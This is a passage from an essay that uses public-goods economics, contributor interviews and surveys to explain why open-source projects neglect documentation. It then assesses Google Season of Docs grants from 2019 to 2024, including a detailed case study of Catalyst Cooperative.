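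Documentation should benefit from outliers as much as code does, but it probably benefits less from ordinary users. Someone who runs into a bug has a reason to report it, because they want it fixed. Once a reader has found a mistake in a tutorial and worked out the right answer, though, they no longer need the correction, so the mistake may stay there for the next reader.

### When one beneficiary pays for everything

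Olson also explained why some groups provide public goods without any special incentive. In what he called a privileged group, at least one member gains enough from the good to justify paying its whole cost, even if everyone else free rides. For example, a shipping company that owns most of the boats in a harbour may build a lighthouse without contributions from the other owners.

Much open-source code probably gets written because a contributor gains enough from it to write it themselves. Intel benefits enough from having Linux run well on its chips to write the necessary code, even though others use the result for free. Maurer and Scotchmer cite surveys from the early 2000s in which 54% or 55% of contributors worked on open source for pay or during working hours. A survey by Lakhani and Wolf found that paid contributors spent 10.3 hours a week on it, compared with 5.7 for volunteers.

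The person most likely to gain enough from documentation to write it is the maintainer who answers questions. Suppose that one in ten of the 500 users who need the guide to semicolons would otherwise ask for help, and that each answer takes ten minutes. The guide takes four hours to write and saves the maintainer 50 answers, or more than eight hours, so it is worth writing even if the maintainer cares nothing about the users. With 100 users it would save less than two hours, and a selfish maintainer would not write it.

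This calculation depends on how users and maintainers behave. If half of the people with questions would ask without looking at the guide, the saving falls to about four hours and the maintainer barely breaks even. A maintainer who ignores questions saves no time by preventing them. Eric Raymond's essay *The Inverse Commons* argues that free riding does not get worse as the number of end users rises, because an extra user adds almost no work for the developers beyond the occasional silly question. It recommends that developers handle those by keeping a list of frequently asked questions and ignoring anyone who hasn't read it. This assumes that somebody has written the list, so extra users are harmless partly because the project already has documentation.

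Companies that sell documentation have less reason to pay for free documentation than for free code. Maurer and Scotchmer list documentation, support and training among the things that firms sell alongside free software. Lerner and Tirole mention that Larry Wall, who created Perl, went to work for O'Reilly, a publisher of manuals for open-source programs. The company best placed to supply free documentation may therefore also lose the most by doing so.

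### Testing the explanation

Free riding applies to code as much as to documentation. Anyone can use the Linux kernel without contributing to it, yet thousands of people write it. Free riding alone therefore can't explain why contributors write code and neglect documentation. The explanation also needs a benefit that authors get from code but not from documentation. Possible benefits, based on the models above, are personal use, reputation and enjoyment.

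Unlike the other two, enjoyment can remove the dilemma altogether. Maurer and Scotchmer note that free riding does not, at least in principle, spoil the pleasure of programming. If a programmer enjoys a four-hour fix as much as five hours of free time, the fix is worth doing even if someone else is certain to do it too. In Bitzer and colleagues' model, people start at once when fun and the pleasure of giving outweigh the effort. When the effort is worthwhile only if they also need the software, one person works while the others wait. If most programmers find writing documentation dull, they will still wait for someone else to write it, even when they write the code without waiting.

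The three explanations lead to different predictions. If personal use matters most, reference pages should be in better shape than tutorials, because experts look up details but never need a tutorial again. If reputation matters most, crediting authors prominently should bring in more pages. If the main problem is that writing documentation is dull, credit should make little difference, and projects would do better to find people who like writing or to pay those who don't.

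The evidence so far does not distinguish between the three explanations. All three would fit GitHub's 2017 survey, in which respondents were more likely to neglect documentation than code. They would also fit a 2004 survey by Henkel and Tins, which Maurer and Scotchmer cite, on the use of Linux inside devices such as phones and DVD players. Its respondents reported a lack of documentation more often than any other obstacle, at 57.5%.

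Lakhani and Wolf's survey suggests that a sense of creativity had the largest effect on how many hours contributors worked, twice that of enjoyment or a salary and three times that of reputation. The survey covered open-source contributors in general, most of whom were there to write code. Self-reported motives also call for some caution. In Henkel and Tins's survey, more than 90% of developers said they wanted to give code back to the community, including those at hardware companies with obvious commercial reasons for taking part.

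### Goods that are costly to use

The standard theory assumes that using a public good takes no effort, so more of it is always better. Sacks (2021), in *Incentives for the Over-Provision of Public Goods*, drops this assumption. Users pay nothing for open-source software, but they have to install it, learn it and cope with its complexity. In Sacks's model, this effort grows faster and faster as contributors add to the software, so beyond some point a further addition makes the software worse for its users.

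Suppose that each feature is worth 10 to every user, and that learning a program with X features costs each user X²/2. Users are then best off with ten features. Suppose also that each of N people can contribute, and that writing x features costs the contributor x²/2. A self-interested contributor keeps adding features until the personal gain from one more, 10 − X, equals the cost of writing it, which is X/N when everyone does an equal share. The total is therefore X = 10N/(N + 1). If contributors instead counted the gain to all N people, they would write the efficient total, X = 10N²/(N² + 1).

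| Population | Features that self-interested contributors supply | Efficient number of features |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 10.0 |

The shortfall nearly vanishes in a large population because the amount of work worth doing is limited, and many people can do almost all of it with little effort each. By contrast, the shortfall grows with the population for a textbook public good, where more is always better.

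Private rewards such as status can lead contributors to write too many features. If each contributor in the example also gets a personal reward of 2 per feature written, a population of 100 supplies about 11.9 features, while the efficient number is still about ten. Sacks finds that in a large population, even a small private reward leads to too much of a good that takes effort to use. In software, contributors gain standing from new features, while users have to learn them. As evidence, Sacks cites a study by Stamelos and colleagues in which larger components of open-source programs had less satisfied users, although larger components may also do harder jobs.

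On this account, documentation falls short partly because projects have too many features. Each new feature adds to what the documentation has to cover. If programmers are rewarded for adding features but not for explaining them, a project can end up with too many features and too little documentation. Its maintainers could then narrow the gap by declining features as well as by finding writers.

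Documentation takes effort to use. Sacks gives the example of Wikipedia's readers, who have to check whether an article is accurate. Software users also have to find the right page and work out whether it applies to their version. Three overlapping tutorials can be worse than one, so rewarding people for every page they write could leave readers with more pages than they want to search.

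## Why contributors to scientific Python libraries put documentation off

The theory of public goods leaves three possible reasons why documentation fares worse than code: contributors have less use for it, gain less reputation from it or enjoy writing it less. *The Types, Roles, and Practices of Documentation* (Geiger, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2018) reports all three from interviews with contributors. The interviewees also described two obstacles that the economic models leave out. Several doubted that they could write well, and some who tried ended up arguing with reviewers about style.

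### The Docathon and the interviews

The study covers data analysis libraries, mostly written in Python. Many of their users are researchers who write short scripts and never trained as programmers. A library has no buttons or menus, so these users depend on the documentation to find out what it can do.

The study grew out of the Docathon, a week in 2017 when contributors worked on documentation instead of new features. People took part online, at a research institute in Berkeley, California, and at two partner institutes. NumFOCUS, a charity that supports scientific open-source software, reported that seven of its projects joined in, including Matplotlib, which draws charts, and pandas, which handles tables of data. Some projects reworded their examples, others standardized the format of their reference text, and a few redesigned their whole websites. NumFOCUS saw many changes that week,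 but that doesn't show whether anyone maintained the pages later.

R. Stuart Geiger and Charlotte Mazel-Cabasse, two ethnographers at the Berkeley institute, had been doing fieldwork for two years on how researchers use computers. They came to the Docathon to study how people collaborate during a short, intense event, and ended up studying documentation. They worked with Nelle Varoquaux and Chris Holdgraf, who had organised the event and contribute to scientific Python libraries themselves. The study's main evidence is 11 interviews of 30 to 90 minutes with the two organisers, seven participants and two contributors who had not attended.

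Eleven interviews can show that a motive or an obstacle exists and how it works for someone who experiences it, but not how common it is, even among scientific Python libraries. All the interviewees were current or former academic researchers, most were men from North America or Europe, and all had written some documentation. The sample therefore leaves out anyone who dislikes documentation enough to avoid it completely, and may understate the reluctance. The two organisers interviewed appear to be Varoquaux and Holdgraf, who co-wrote the paper. Geiger and colleagues warn that their interviewees do not represent open-source developers in general, and they expect different problems in company-run projects, where professional writers often do this work.

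### The paradox of documentation

Programmers often say that people contribute to open source to solve their own problems. But the people who know enough to write documentation need it least. One interviewee said that "the docs don't help you at all, because you know what they said".

Experts also forget what it was like to be new to the software. The same interviewee worried about lacking the empathy to write for newcomers, who still remember what recently confused them. Another, a core developer of several projects, called documentation "both the right place and the wrong place to start" for a new contributor, because newcomers notice what is unclear but can't yet tell how the parts of the software fit together. By the time they can, they no longer see what a newcomer needs.

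In NumFOCUS's *An Interview with Tom Caswell, Matplotlib Lead Developer*, Caswell describes the same problem from the expert's side. Caswell is too deep in the code to know what a new user needs, and expects to write too much or refer to things the reader has never heard of. Caswell would rather hear from a user who has just spent an hour working out one function, because that user now understands it and still knows which sentence would have saved the hour. The user no longer needs that sentence either, but adding it takes only a little goodwill.

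One interviewee's experience shows two of the exceptions to the paradox. This developer said, "We all hate writing documentation", but wrote it anyway, partly because they forgot how their own software worked. Users also kept emailing to ask how to use a program, and after about the fifth reply the developer put the explanation on a web page, then added some reference text and examples. As the economic reasoning predicts, the time saved on answering questions was enough reason to write documentation, even for someone who hates the task.

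Documentation can also help its author while the code is still changing. One of the Docathon's organisers used it to check that a method worked and to understand when it didn't. The other recalled that it became much easier to persuade people to try one project's software after its team overhauled the website, without really changing the code. Maintainers who compete for users have a reason to write good introductory pages, even if they never read those pages themselves.

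### Enjoyment and guilt

A large majority of the eleven enjoyed documentation less than writing features or fixing bugs. They compared it to eating vegetables or biting the bullet. Two said they enjoyed it as much as coding. Both had very good English and a lot of experience with other kinds of writing, and one was an organiser of the Docathon. Some others disliked the writing but were satisfied when it was finished. One of these chose tasks by how much good an hour of work would do, and ranked documentation high.

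Holdgraf and Varoquaux surveyed contributors at a scientific computing conference in 2017. According to Geiger and colleagues, the survey asked respondents what share of their time they usually spent on documentation and what share they should spend. On average, respondents thought they should spend roughly 20% more time on it. This could mean going from 10% of their time to 12%, or from 10% to 30%. The second reading seems likelier, because the paper plots the gap between each respondent's two shares. Respondents also enjoyed writing and reviewing documentation less than writing and reviewing code, and felt they got less credit for it.

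The paper calls the gap "Documentation Guilt". The term suggests that contributors neglect documentation for some reason other than thinking it unimportant. But it is easy to say that one should do more of a worthy task, and the answers don't show what respondents would give up to do it.

### Credit for documentation

Many interviewees who regularly wrote documentation for large projects felt that others praised it less than new features or bug fixes and saw it as less important and less technical. Developers usually document a feature after finishing the code, and by then they tend to move on to something that seems more urgent. One interviewee also feared that projects would steer women towards this less valued work. Geiger and colleagues could not test that in their study and leave it for future research.

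Another contributor, who maintains a large and complex project, had the opposite experience and received far more positive responses to documentation than to code. The contributor explained that colleagues who hate writing documentation are especially grateful to someone who does it. Both accounts may be accurate, since projects differ. But a tutorial could bring its author more thanks than a new feature would and still count for less when the project picks its next maintainer.

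In *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024), Meluso, Casari and colleagues studied credit across open source. They asked 142 people, recruited on Twitter in 2022, to rate how often they received credit for their tasks on a five-point scale. The average was 2.96, near the middle of the scale, which they interpret as credit for about half of all tasks. But a rating is not really a percentage, and the recruitment messages mentioned credit, so people who feel strongly about it may have been more likely to answer. Even so, only 19% were dissatisfied with how often they received credit.

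The researchers did not measure documentation separately, so the study can't show whether people who write it get less credit than programmers. Some respondents complained that GitHub's list of contributors counts only accepted changes to a project's files and leaves out work such as sorting bug reports. Documentation is usually among those files, so the people who write it probably appear on the list. However, one respondent said fully automated credit doesn't feel as if anyone has noticed the work.

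The order of the questions also affected the answers. Meluso and colleagues first asked some respondents how often nobody else knew about their work, and first asked others how often two or more people knew. The first group then rated credit as about 30% more important than the second group did. Interviews about the neglect of documentation, mostly with people who had just attended an event to remedy it, could influence answers in a similar way.

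### Skill and arguments over style

Programmers seldom learn to write documentation, and one organiser thought that people might enjoy it more if they felt competent at it. Several interviewees were not native English speakers, and many said that documentation demands much better English than code does. Authors must also learn special tools. To document the inputs of `load_table`, for example, a programmer has to write notes in a set format, which a tool then turns into a reference page. The format differs between projects.

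Reviewers can run code to see whether it works, but they have no such test for a tutorial. They can disagree about its tone, whether to include jokes and how much the reader already knows. Programmers call long arguments over trivial details bikeshedding. One newcomer's contribution stalled because the developers thought the text was "more like an opinion". Some interviewees found reference pages easier to contribute than tutorials because the pages' fixed structure leaves little to argue about.

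Caswell described getting 50 comments on a single documentation change, many of them about commas and spaces. Caswell is now willing to accept any change that doesn't make the documentation worse, since correcting a comma often takes less time than writing a comment about it. This is an easy way to keep volunteers, but it doesn't help organise the documentation. Matplotlib's documentation would fill about 3,000 pages, which Caswell reckons is half of what the library needs, and even Caswell struggles to find things in it. Caswell admits making this worse by asking people to add every interesting example they posted elsewhere.

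### Six kinds of motivation

Geiger and colleagues arranged the reasons for writing documentation on a scale from external to internal motives, which they took from the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci. The examples below illustrate the six kinds of motive with the guide on loading files that use semicolons.

| Kind of motivation | Place on the scale | Why someone writes the guide |
|---|---|---|
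| Reward | Fully external | A foundation pays for it |
| Regulation | Fully external | The project will not accept the author's new feature without it |
| Introjection | Slightly external | The author hopes for thanks, or feels guilty about users' unanswered questions |
| Identification | Mixed | The author finds the work dull, but the library needs the guide to succeed |
| Integration | Slightly internal | The author thinks that explaining one's software is right, and is pleased to have finished |
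| Enjoyment | Fully internal | The author likes writing |

Most interviewees wrote documentation without pay or compulsion, and without enjoying it, so their motives belong in the middle of the table. A sense of duty leads contributors to write documentation, but this work competes with code they would enjoy writing. This may explain why contributors who believe in documentation keep postponing it. Projects can try to motivate people with money or rules, or look for people who like to write.

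### Volunteers who publish under their own names

Many people who like to write publish outside the projects. *Why People Contribute Software Documentation* (Arya, Guo and Robillard, 2024) reports interviews with 26 volunteers who regularly make blog posts, tutorials or videos about software. Half of them used this work as a portfolio for employers or customers. Others wanted to learn a subject by explaining it, or to keep notes for themselves. One had spent three hours fixing a problem, then another three hours finding the same solution a month later. Some combined programming with another interest, such as teaching or making videos, and some were dissatisfied with the existing documentation.

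People who write to learn or to keep notes avoid the paradox of documentation, because they benefit from the writing too. Reputation is also a stronger motive on a personal blog than on a project's website, because the author's name is at the top and no reviewer can block the post. This gives some support to the idea that people would write more documentation if they were credited prominently. But Arya and colleagues interviewed only people who already wrote regularly, so their study can't show whether credit would persuade anyone else.

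Volunteers who choose their own subjects don't necessarily fill the gaps that matter most. Arya, Guo and Robillard's longer paper on the same interviews, *The Software Documentor Mindset* (2024), reports that 21 of the 26 interviewees chose topics from their own experience and 15 from personal interest, while seven looked for subjects that lacked good documentation. Volunteers also don't have to update what they write. Gommers, Mendonça and Lee complained in *NEP 44 — Restructuring the NumPy documentation* (2020) that people searching for help with NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays, may find an outdated unofficial tutorial before the current official pages.

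### Who contributes to NumPy

A 2020 survey of 1,236 NumPy users included 88 who had contributed to the library. NumPy's *Contributions*, the published analysis, reports that 74% of the 88 had contributed code and 48% documentation. Among respondents who had contributed to other open-source projects, the figures were 71% and 36%. Correcting a single typo may count as contributing documentation, so these figures don't show how much of the total effort went to documentation.

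Among survey respondents who had never contributed to NumPy but wanted to, 75% of those who answered said they would like to work on code, and 63%, or 382 people, chose documentation. That is about nine times the number of respondents who had contributed documentation to NumPy. Nearly 300 of them were interested in tutorials and similar teaching material. Saying yes in a survey is easy, and many of these people may know too little about the library to write a good tutorial. Still, NumPy seems to have had more trouble turning interest into finished pages than finding interested people.

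### Rules that require documentation

Some projects refuse to accept a new feature until its author has documented it. Geiger and colleagues' interviewees described such rules, which typically require a reference page. NumPy's contributor guide, for example, includes the rule "All code should be documented" and tells contributors to describe any changed behaviour in the notes that become NumPy's reference pages.

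A project that requires documentation before accepting code can't ask for too much of it. Suppose a programmer has changed a private copy of `load_table` so that it reads compressed files. Getting the change into the official library would save three hours of reapplying it after every new release. The programmer will spend half an hour on a line for the reference page, but not four hours on a how-to guide. If the project insists on the guide, the programmer may keep the change private, and other users get neither the feature nor the guide. Writing documentation also takes more effort for people who find English difficult.

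NumPy's documentation is much as one would expect given its rule. In 2020 Gommers and colleagues described the reference guide as "quite complete", with every function documented, but found few how-to guides and a lot of scope for better tutorials. NumPy 2.4.2's guide for documentation contributors still includes a request for tutorials, how-to guides and explanations, but the same request appears in an older version, so it could be out of date.

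The rule may not explain this pattern, which would also appear if experts mostly wrote the pages they use themselves or the ones that are easiest to write.

Documentation rules can require more than reference pages. *Contributing*, the contributor guide for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, requires contributors who add a feature to explain it in the user guide, with short pieces of code and a statement of how the time and memory needed will grow with the amount of data. They must also supply examples that show why the feature is useful in practice.

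Even a strict documentation rule applies to one feature at a time, and the person documenting the feature has just become an expert on it. No single change to the code requires a beginner's introduction to the whole library, so no contributor has to write one. Matplotlib has been pushing contributors to add an example with every new feature, but Caswell most wanted a 200-page introduction by someone who can write and has empathy for users. Caswell had turned down offers to write a book for lack of time, and hoped to get a technical writer to do it. NumPy also looked for outside help with what its reference pages lacked, and applied to Google for a grant in 2021.

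## Google's grants for technical writers, 2019 to 2024

NumPy got its grant in 2021, when it was one of 30 open-source projects that Google paid to hire a technical writer. The money came from Google Season of Docs, which ran every year from 2019 to 2024 and included more than 130 projects. Plenty of writers wanted the work. It was harder to teach them the software and check their pages, which only the maintainers could do, so the grants did not fully avoid the paradox of documentation by paying outsiders to do the explaining.

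### Stipends and mentors, 2019 and 2020

For the first two rounds, Google acted as an intermediary between technical writers and open-source organisations. According to Google's *Technical writer guide* for 2019, organisations published lists of writing tasks, and writers sent Google proposals for the tasks they liked. Google forwarded each proposal to the organisation concerned, which picked the ones it wanted to mentor. The writer then had about four weeks to get to know the open-source project and just under three months to write, or nearly six for a long-running writing project. The mentors were members of the open-source project, and Google warned writers that their mentors might know little about technical communication.

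A writer who finished received a single stipend of $6,000, adjusted for prices in the writer's home country to between $2,400 and $6,600. In 2020 Google also gave organisations $500 for each writer they mentored, but noted that this money generally didn't go to the mentor. Mentors therefore explained the software and reviewed the pages for little or no pay.

Both organisations and writers were keen to take part. Nearly 200 organisations applied for 50 places in 2019, according to Google. More than 500 writers applied in 2020, and Google (2020) counted over 800 proposals from them, although only 79 projects were completed. Professional writers evidently don't share programmers' reluctance to write documentation, provided that they are paid.

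Google learned little about what the documentation achieved, because it asked participants only whether they were satisfied. A mentor could be satisfied because the new pages helped users, or because they enjoyed working with the writer. Chen and Maddox (2019), who created the programme, reported that 91.7% of mentors had a positive experience and wanted to mentor again, and that 88% of writers had a positive experience. For the next round, Google's *Season of Docs announces results of 2020 program* (2021) reported positive experiences for 85% of mentors and 96% of writers.

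### Grants from 2021

In 2021 Google made projects responsible for hiring their own technical writers. Each organisation now applied by proposing a budget and its own measures of success for solving a documentation problem. Google's example of a good proposal described a project whose Windows users lacked clear installation instructions. The project would write a short guide and expect 50% fewer reports of Windows installation problems.

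Accepted organisations received between $5,000 and $15,000, chose their own writers and set their pay. Google paid 40% of the grant once the organisation had hired a writer, and the other 60% after receiving a final evaluation and a case study, which it published. It sent the organisation three surveys over the following year.

| Round | Who received the money | Organisations that applied | Projects finished |
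|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Writers | Nearly 200 | 44 |
| 2020 | Writers | About 120 | 79 |
| 2021 | Projects | 82 | 30 |
| 2022 | Projects | 67 | 30 |
| 2023 | Projects | – | 13 |
| 2024 | Projects | – | 11 |

The 2020 applicant figure is an estimate based on Google's statement that 30% fewer organisations applied in 2021. The last column counts writers' projects up to 2020 and organisations after that, and an organisation could have two writers.

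Google's report on the 2021 round is the most detailed account of any year. Google accepted 30 of the 82 applicants. The average request was $10,200 and the median $10,000. Three organisations received the full $15,000 and three the minimum. The whole round therefore cost roughly $300,000, excluding Google's own staff. Most projects hoped to reduce the number of questions maintainers had to answer, or to attract more users and contributors. More than half considered their existing documentation lacking, disorganised or outdated.

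Half of the 30 produced tutorials or how-to guides, and tutorials came up in the case studies more often than any other kind of documentation. The scientific Python libraries struggled to get these pages from their own contributors, so the grants seem to have paid for documentation that volunteers were not supplying.

Dhillon and McKean (2021), in *Season of Docs announces results of 2021 program*, reported that all 30 organisations had finished and that 93% had a positive experience. At that stage most had not had time to find out whether their new pages worked. The follow-up surveys are more useful. By November 2022, 25 of the 30 had answered a question about their measures of success:

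- 18 had met their original measures.
- 5 had met revised ones.
- 2 thought it was too soon to tell.

No project reported a failure. If all five that didn't answer had failed, 18 of 30 (60%) would still have met their original goals.

Google also asked whether the projects were still working with their writers. Of the 24 that answered, 18 were, and four of these were paying them. This is a generous definition, since Google counted writers who merely remained available to answer questions, but a writer who already knows the software is still much more useful to a project than a stranger. Some projects also built on the grant. Metanorma, which makes tools for writing technical standards, had so many qualified applicants that it found matching money for an additional writer. Moja Global, a climate-software project, set up a working group so that more people could help with its documentation.

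### The later rounds

For 2022, Google accepted 31 of 67 applicants, and 30 finished. Seventeen of the 31 were repeat applicants. The median request rose to $12,150, but the projects hired 58 writers, so the average grant of $11,679 comes to about $6,200 per writer, close to Google's starting stipend in 2019. More than 190 writers had joined a public list of people interested in the work. At the end, 93% of organisations had a positive experience and 90% felt their documentation project had succeeded. Casbin, which makes access-control software, reported that daily visits almost doubled after it released new documentation.

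Other projects reported similar results, several of which McKean (2024) collected in *Solving community problems with documentation*, for a talk about the programme. Redoc saw a 95% increase in users viewing one set of pages. WasmEdge went from two documentation contributors to 25. In November 2021, a link to a wiki page could settle 95% of the questions that developers at Oppia, an education project, asked in the public chat about the code's structure and how to do things. These results are encouraging, but McKean was choosing highlights. One of them, a 20% fall in beginners' questions at Mautic, is described in the present tense and may be the project's target instead of its result.

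The programme shrank to 13 projects in 2023 and 11 in 2024. The 2024 projects included databases, AI tools, programming languages and medical software. Google (2024) listed the problems the projects most often aimed to solve, including disorganised pages, trouble with installation, outdated text and users who did not understand the software's subject. One participant advised others to stay flexible, because the most urgent items on the first day may seem less important by the end.

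### A project that finished 30% of its plan

Catalyst Cooperative, one of the eleven, maintains PUDL, a database that cleans and combines US government data on the energy sector so that researchers, journalists and non-profits can use it. Sharpe's *Catalyst Cooperative 2024 Google Season of Docs Case Study* is an unusually frank account of what happened.

Catalyst's documentation was spread across a documentation site, the cooperative's own website and a README. The three overlapped, and none was organised around what different kinds of user needed. With a grant of $8,500, Catalyst planned to have a writer do the following:

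1. Work through the existing pages as three typical users would: someone downloading a table about power-plant generators, someone fetching the latest version of the whole database, and someone setting up a computer to contribute code.
2. Plan which information belonged on which site, and remove the duplicates.
3. Build a page that guides newcomers to the ten most useful tables.
4. Write guidelines so that later additions would go in the right place.

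Catalyst also set its measures of success in advance. Besides having the guidelines, it wanted 20% more users and 10% more pull requests from outsiders. It wanted at most a quarter of the questions it received to come from new users who could not find one of the ten main tables.

The hiring went well. Catalyst asked for writing samples, interviewed candidates from around the world and chose someone who had already worked with its code in a meaningful way. The writer communicated often and spent almost half of the time at the start exploring the documentation in the role of different users. After 160 hours of the writer's work, the results were as follows:

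| Planned work | Completed |
|---|---|
| Plan of what belongs on which site | 100% |
| Reorganise the pages according to the plan | 70% |
| Reorganise them around the three typical users | 0% |
| Clarify the data dictionary, example notebooks and data-browsing page | 0% |
| Rework the descriptions of tables and columns | 0% |
| Rework the descriptions of data sources | 25% |
| Page for the ten most useful tables | 0% |
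| Improve the notes in the code for those tables | 0% |
| Short account of the work | 100% |

Sharpe put the whole project at 30% complete. Most of the changes that reached users were small, such as repaired links and reworded descriptions. It was too early to apply the measures of success, and Sharpe doubted that such minor changes would visibly affect them.

Sharpe gives several reasons. The documentation is full of energy jargon, and the writer didn't know the sector well enough to suggest how users might want the pages arranged. Catalyst lacked the money to pay its own staff to supervise and review the work, and some pull requests for small corrections went unread. Halfway through, Catalyst also changed its mind about two of the tasks because it wanted to switch to a different tool for browsing the data and to find out which tables people used before making a page about them. It chose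 to end the project early, partly because managing the writer was taking too much time.

Catalyst had asked for structural reform and received small corrections. Sharpe thinks its detailed spreadsheet of tasks may have encouraged this, and would now also describe the overall aim. But a newcomer to a specialised subject can fix a link on the first day, whereas redesigning the documentation requires knowing what the data are for. Documentation is scarce because it requires this kind of expert knowledge, and the grant did not change that.

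By Google's measure, this would count as a success of sorts, because in the 2022 report an organisation completes the programme when it submits its case study, however much of the documentation exists by then. The 100% completion rate for 2021 therefore doesn't mean that 30 projects finished the pages they had planned. Most projects were probably happier than Catalyst, but many ran into the same difficulties.

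### Choosing and hiring a writer

OSGeo, a foundation that covers about 50 open-source mapping projects, received two writers in 2019. In Google's *Insights from mixing writers with open source* (2020), Cameron Shorter, who co-mentored them, wrote that the projects said they urgently needed better documentation but struggled to explain what needed fixing. OSGeo also found that it had no definition of good documentation to compare its pages with. It helped start The Good Docs Project, which collects documentation templates, and one of the writers helped about 50 projects update their introductory guides.

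Shorter also looked closely at QGIS, one of OSGeo's most successful programs. QGIS was short of technical writers, but its bigger problems were a lack of direction and poor use of people who offered to help. If these problems are common, paying for one more writer will help less than the theory of underproduction suggests, because projects aren't set up to use the help they already get.

In 2021, organisers found recruiting, hiring and paying writers the hardest part of the programme. Few had hired one before. A large number of applicants can make hiring harder, and OSGeo's *Season of Docs Lessons Learned 2019* describes the problem of some people applying to every project, each of which then had to deal with them. By 2022, projects were advising one another to interview fewer candidates, watch them work in a live exercise and ask how they would learn what they needed to know about the subject.

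Small international contracts also cause problems. Some writers lived in countries with restrictions on payments, and others lost part of their fee to currency conversion. Several dropped out because of illness or a full-time job. In 2022, the defence ministry of one writer's country confiscated the hardware the writer was supposed to document.

### Bringing the writer into the project

An outside writer has to learn the software, the publishing tools and the community's habits. Projects in the 2021 round underestimated how long this takes. Tina Luedtke, who took part that year and later joined Google as a technical writer, wrote on Google's blog that a third of the project's timeline went to understanding the software, its users and the existing pages. Luedtke also warned that developers may push back if they feel protective of their pages or doubt the writer's technical knowledge.

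This fits poorly with a six-month grant. The project pays for the writer to learn at the start, and loses most of that knowledge if the writer leaves at the end. The 18 projects that kept in touch with their writers were partly protected against this loss, but only four had found the money to keep paying them.

### The maintainers' time

The 2022 projects warned that reviewing documentation is as intensive as reviewing code and takes at least as long. McKean listed slow review as a recurring problem and quoted a contributor to the Julia programming language who found that reviewers must check every word of documentation.

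A maintainer could write the guide to loading files that use semicolons in four hours. If a hired writer does it instead, in 15 paid hours, and the maintainer spends an hour and a half answering questions and the same again checking the draft, the maintainer saves one hour. A second round of corrections may erase that saving. By the tenth guide, the writer might need only half an hour of the maintainer's time, which would save the maintainer three and a half hours per guide. The benefit of hiring a writer therefore comes late, and a short grant may run out soon after the larger savings begin. A maintainer who would never have written the guide loses three hours even when everything goes well, although users gain a guide.

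Companies with permanent writers have this problem as well. Bhat, Arawjo and colleagues (2026), in *A Second Set of Eyes*, interviewed 31 experienced technical writers from different organisations about how documentation gets checked. In general, the writer first reviews the draft alone. Developers or other experts then check its accuracy, editors check the language, and sometimes a person tries the instructions from start to finish. After publication, users report mistakes. The writers are accountable for quality, but the experts they need are not obliged to help, and reviewing is a secondary task for most of them. The interviews give only the writers' side. One participant, when shown the findings, agreed only in part, and thought that quality depends mainly on how well the writer understands the software independently. Catalyst's experience fits both views, since a writer who already knew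 the energy sector would have needed less of Catalyst's time.

Daniel Beck, a technical writer who also maintains open-source software, described the problem from experience at FOSDEM (2025), a conference for open-source developers. As a student, Beck offered to work on a library's documentation for free. One maintainer was delighted. The other, who was doing most of the work, had no time to teach Beck the tools and wanted to wait until a major rewrite was finished. The documentation project came to nothing, and the rewrite appeared after Beck graduated. Beck thinks maintainers often misjudge their own time and skills as well as the writer's, partly because maintainers and writers so rarely work together. A grant would have rescued this project only if it had also paid for some of the second maintainer's time.

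### What the results can establish

Season of Docs provides good evidence that a modest sum can get documentation written, including tutorials, and that willing writers are easy to find. It provides weaker evidence that the documentation was effective.

The projects chose their own measures, could revise them later and reported the results themselves. Google did not make the final payment depend on success, so the projects had no immediate financial reason to exaggerate. But the case studies were public, and an organisation that hoped to take part again had a reason to sound satisfied. The measures also differed so much that adding up the successes means little. In 2021 projects commonly hoped for fewer reports and questions from users, while in 2022 some proposed to count a rise in reports as a success, since it would be a sign that people were using the software.

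Even a sensible, honestly reported measure can improve for reasons other than better documentation. A project that attracts more users will get more visits to its documentation whether or not anyone has rewritten it. Sharpe makes a similar point about Catalyst, where any improvement might take so long to appear that changes elsewhere in the software could explain it.

Google could have evaluated the grants better by comparing the funded projects with the organisations it turned down, 52 in 2021 and 36 in 2022. These organisations had also cared enough about a documentation problem to write a proposal. Much of what the funded projects measured, such as bug reports and pull requests, is usually public for any open-source project. Suppose that questions fell at 18 of 25 funded projects but also at 15 of 25 rejected ones. The grants would then account for about three of the 18 successes.

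The rejected organisations might have been weaker to begin with, so comparing them with the funded ones would make the grants look better than they were. Google could have reduced this problem by comparing only the proposals it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, or avoided it by choosing at random among these borderline proposals. With a few dozen projects a year, the comparison could have detected only large effects. It would also have required basic facts about each project, such as its age and how many contributors and users it had, which Google did not collect in 2021 or 2022.

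Google's published list of follow-up questions also did not include whether anyone had kept the new pages up to date. Outdated pages can go uncorrected for years even in popular projects, so upkeep may matter more in the long run than how many people visited the pages in the first twelve months. Google has also published fewer results for the rounds after 2021. In mid-2024, its report on the 2022 round still listed the follow-up surveys as forthcoming. Google (2023) promised a summary of the 2023 case studies for early 2024, but Google's page of summary reports, last updated in July 2025, lists only 2021 and 2022.

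### The end of the programme

In December 2024 Google was still telling readers to look out for news of the 2025 round. On 1 May 2025, the day it had planned to start the follow-up surveys of the 2024 projects, Google (2025) announced that the programme was over. The announcement gives no reason and does not suggest that the grants had failed. Cost is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because eleven grants of at most $15,000 come to no more than $165,000, though running the programme also took staff time. Google may also have thought it had learned enough, or preferred other ways of supporting documentation.

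Google left the case studies online and paid for guides based on them. *Introducing New Open Source Documentation Resources* (Google, 2025) describes more than 200 case studies and project reports. Only 84 are case studies from the years of grants, and the rest are writers' reports from 2019 and 2020, when nobody was measuring results. Google thought it unrealistic to expect busy maintainers to read them all, so it worked with Beck and Erin Kissane to summarize the lessons.

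The Docs Advisor is a guide for maintainers who are planning documentation work. It covers choosing an approach, finding out what users need, reviewing existing documentation, and then writing, evaluating and maintaining the pages. It comes with 13 "archetypes", short descriptions of common kinds of documentation project. The Audit, for example, is a review of existing pages, and The Migration is a move from one publishing tool to another. Beck explained that each archetype gives the project's purpose, the people it needs, how to tell when it is finished and what tends to go wrong. A typical risk of a migration is that someone tries to rewrite the pages at the same time.

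These guides could help a project like OSGeo, which wanted better documentation but didn't know what to ask for, though they can't make up for the time that Catalyst lacked. Google said it would continue to support documentation through sponsorships and workshops. Its *Documenting the manual* (2026) later described how it sponsors the maintainer of the Linux manual pages. Google also sponsors Open Web Docs, which employs writers to document web technology.

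## Linux man-pages and MDN, where companies pay permanent writers

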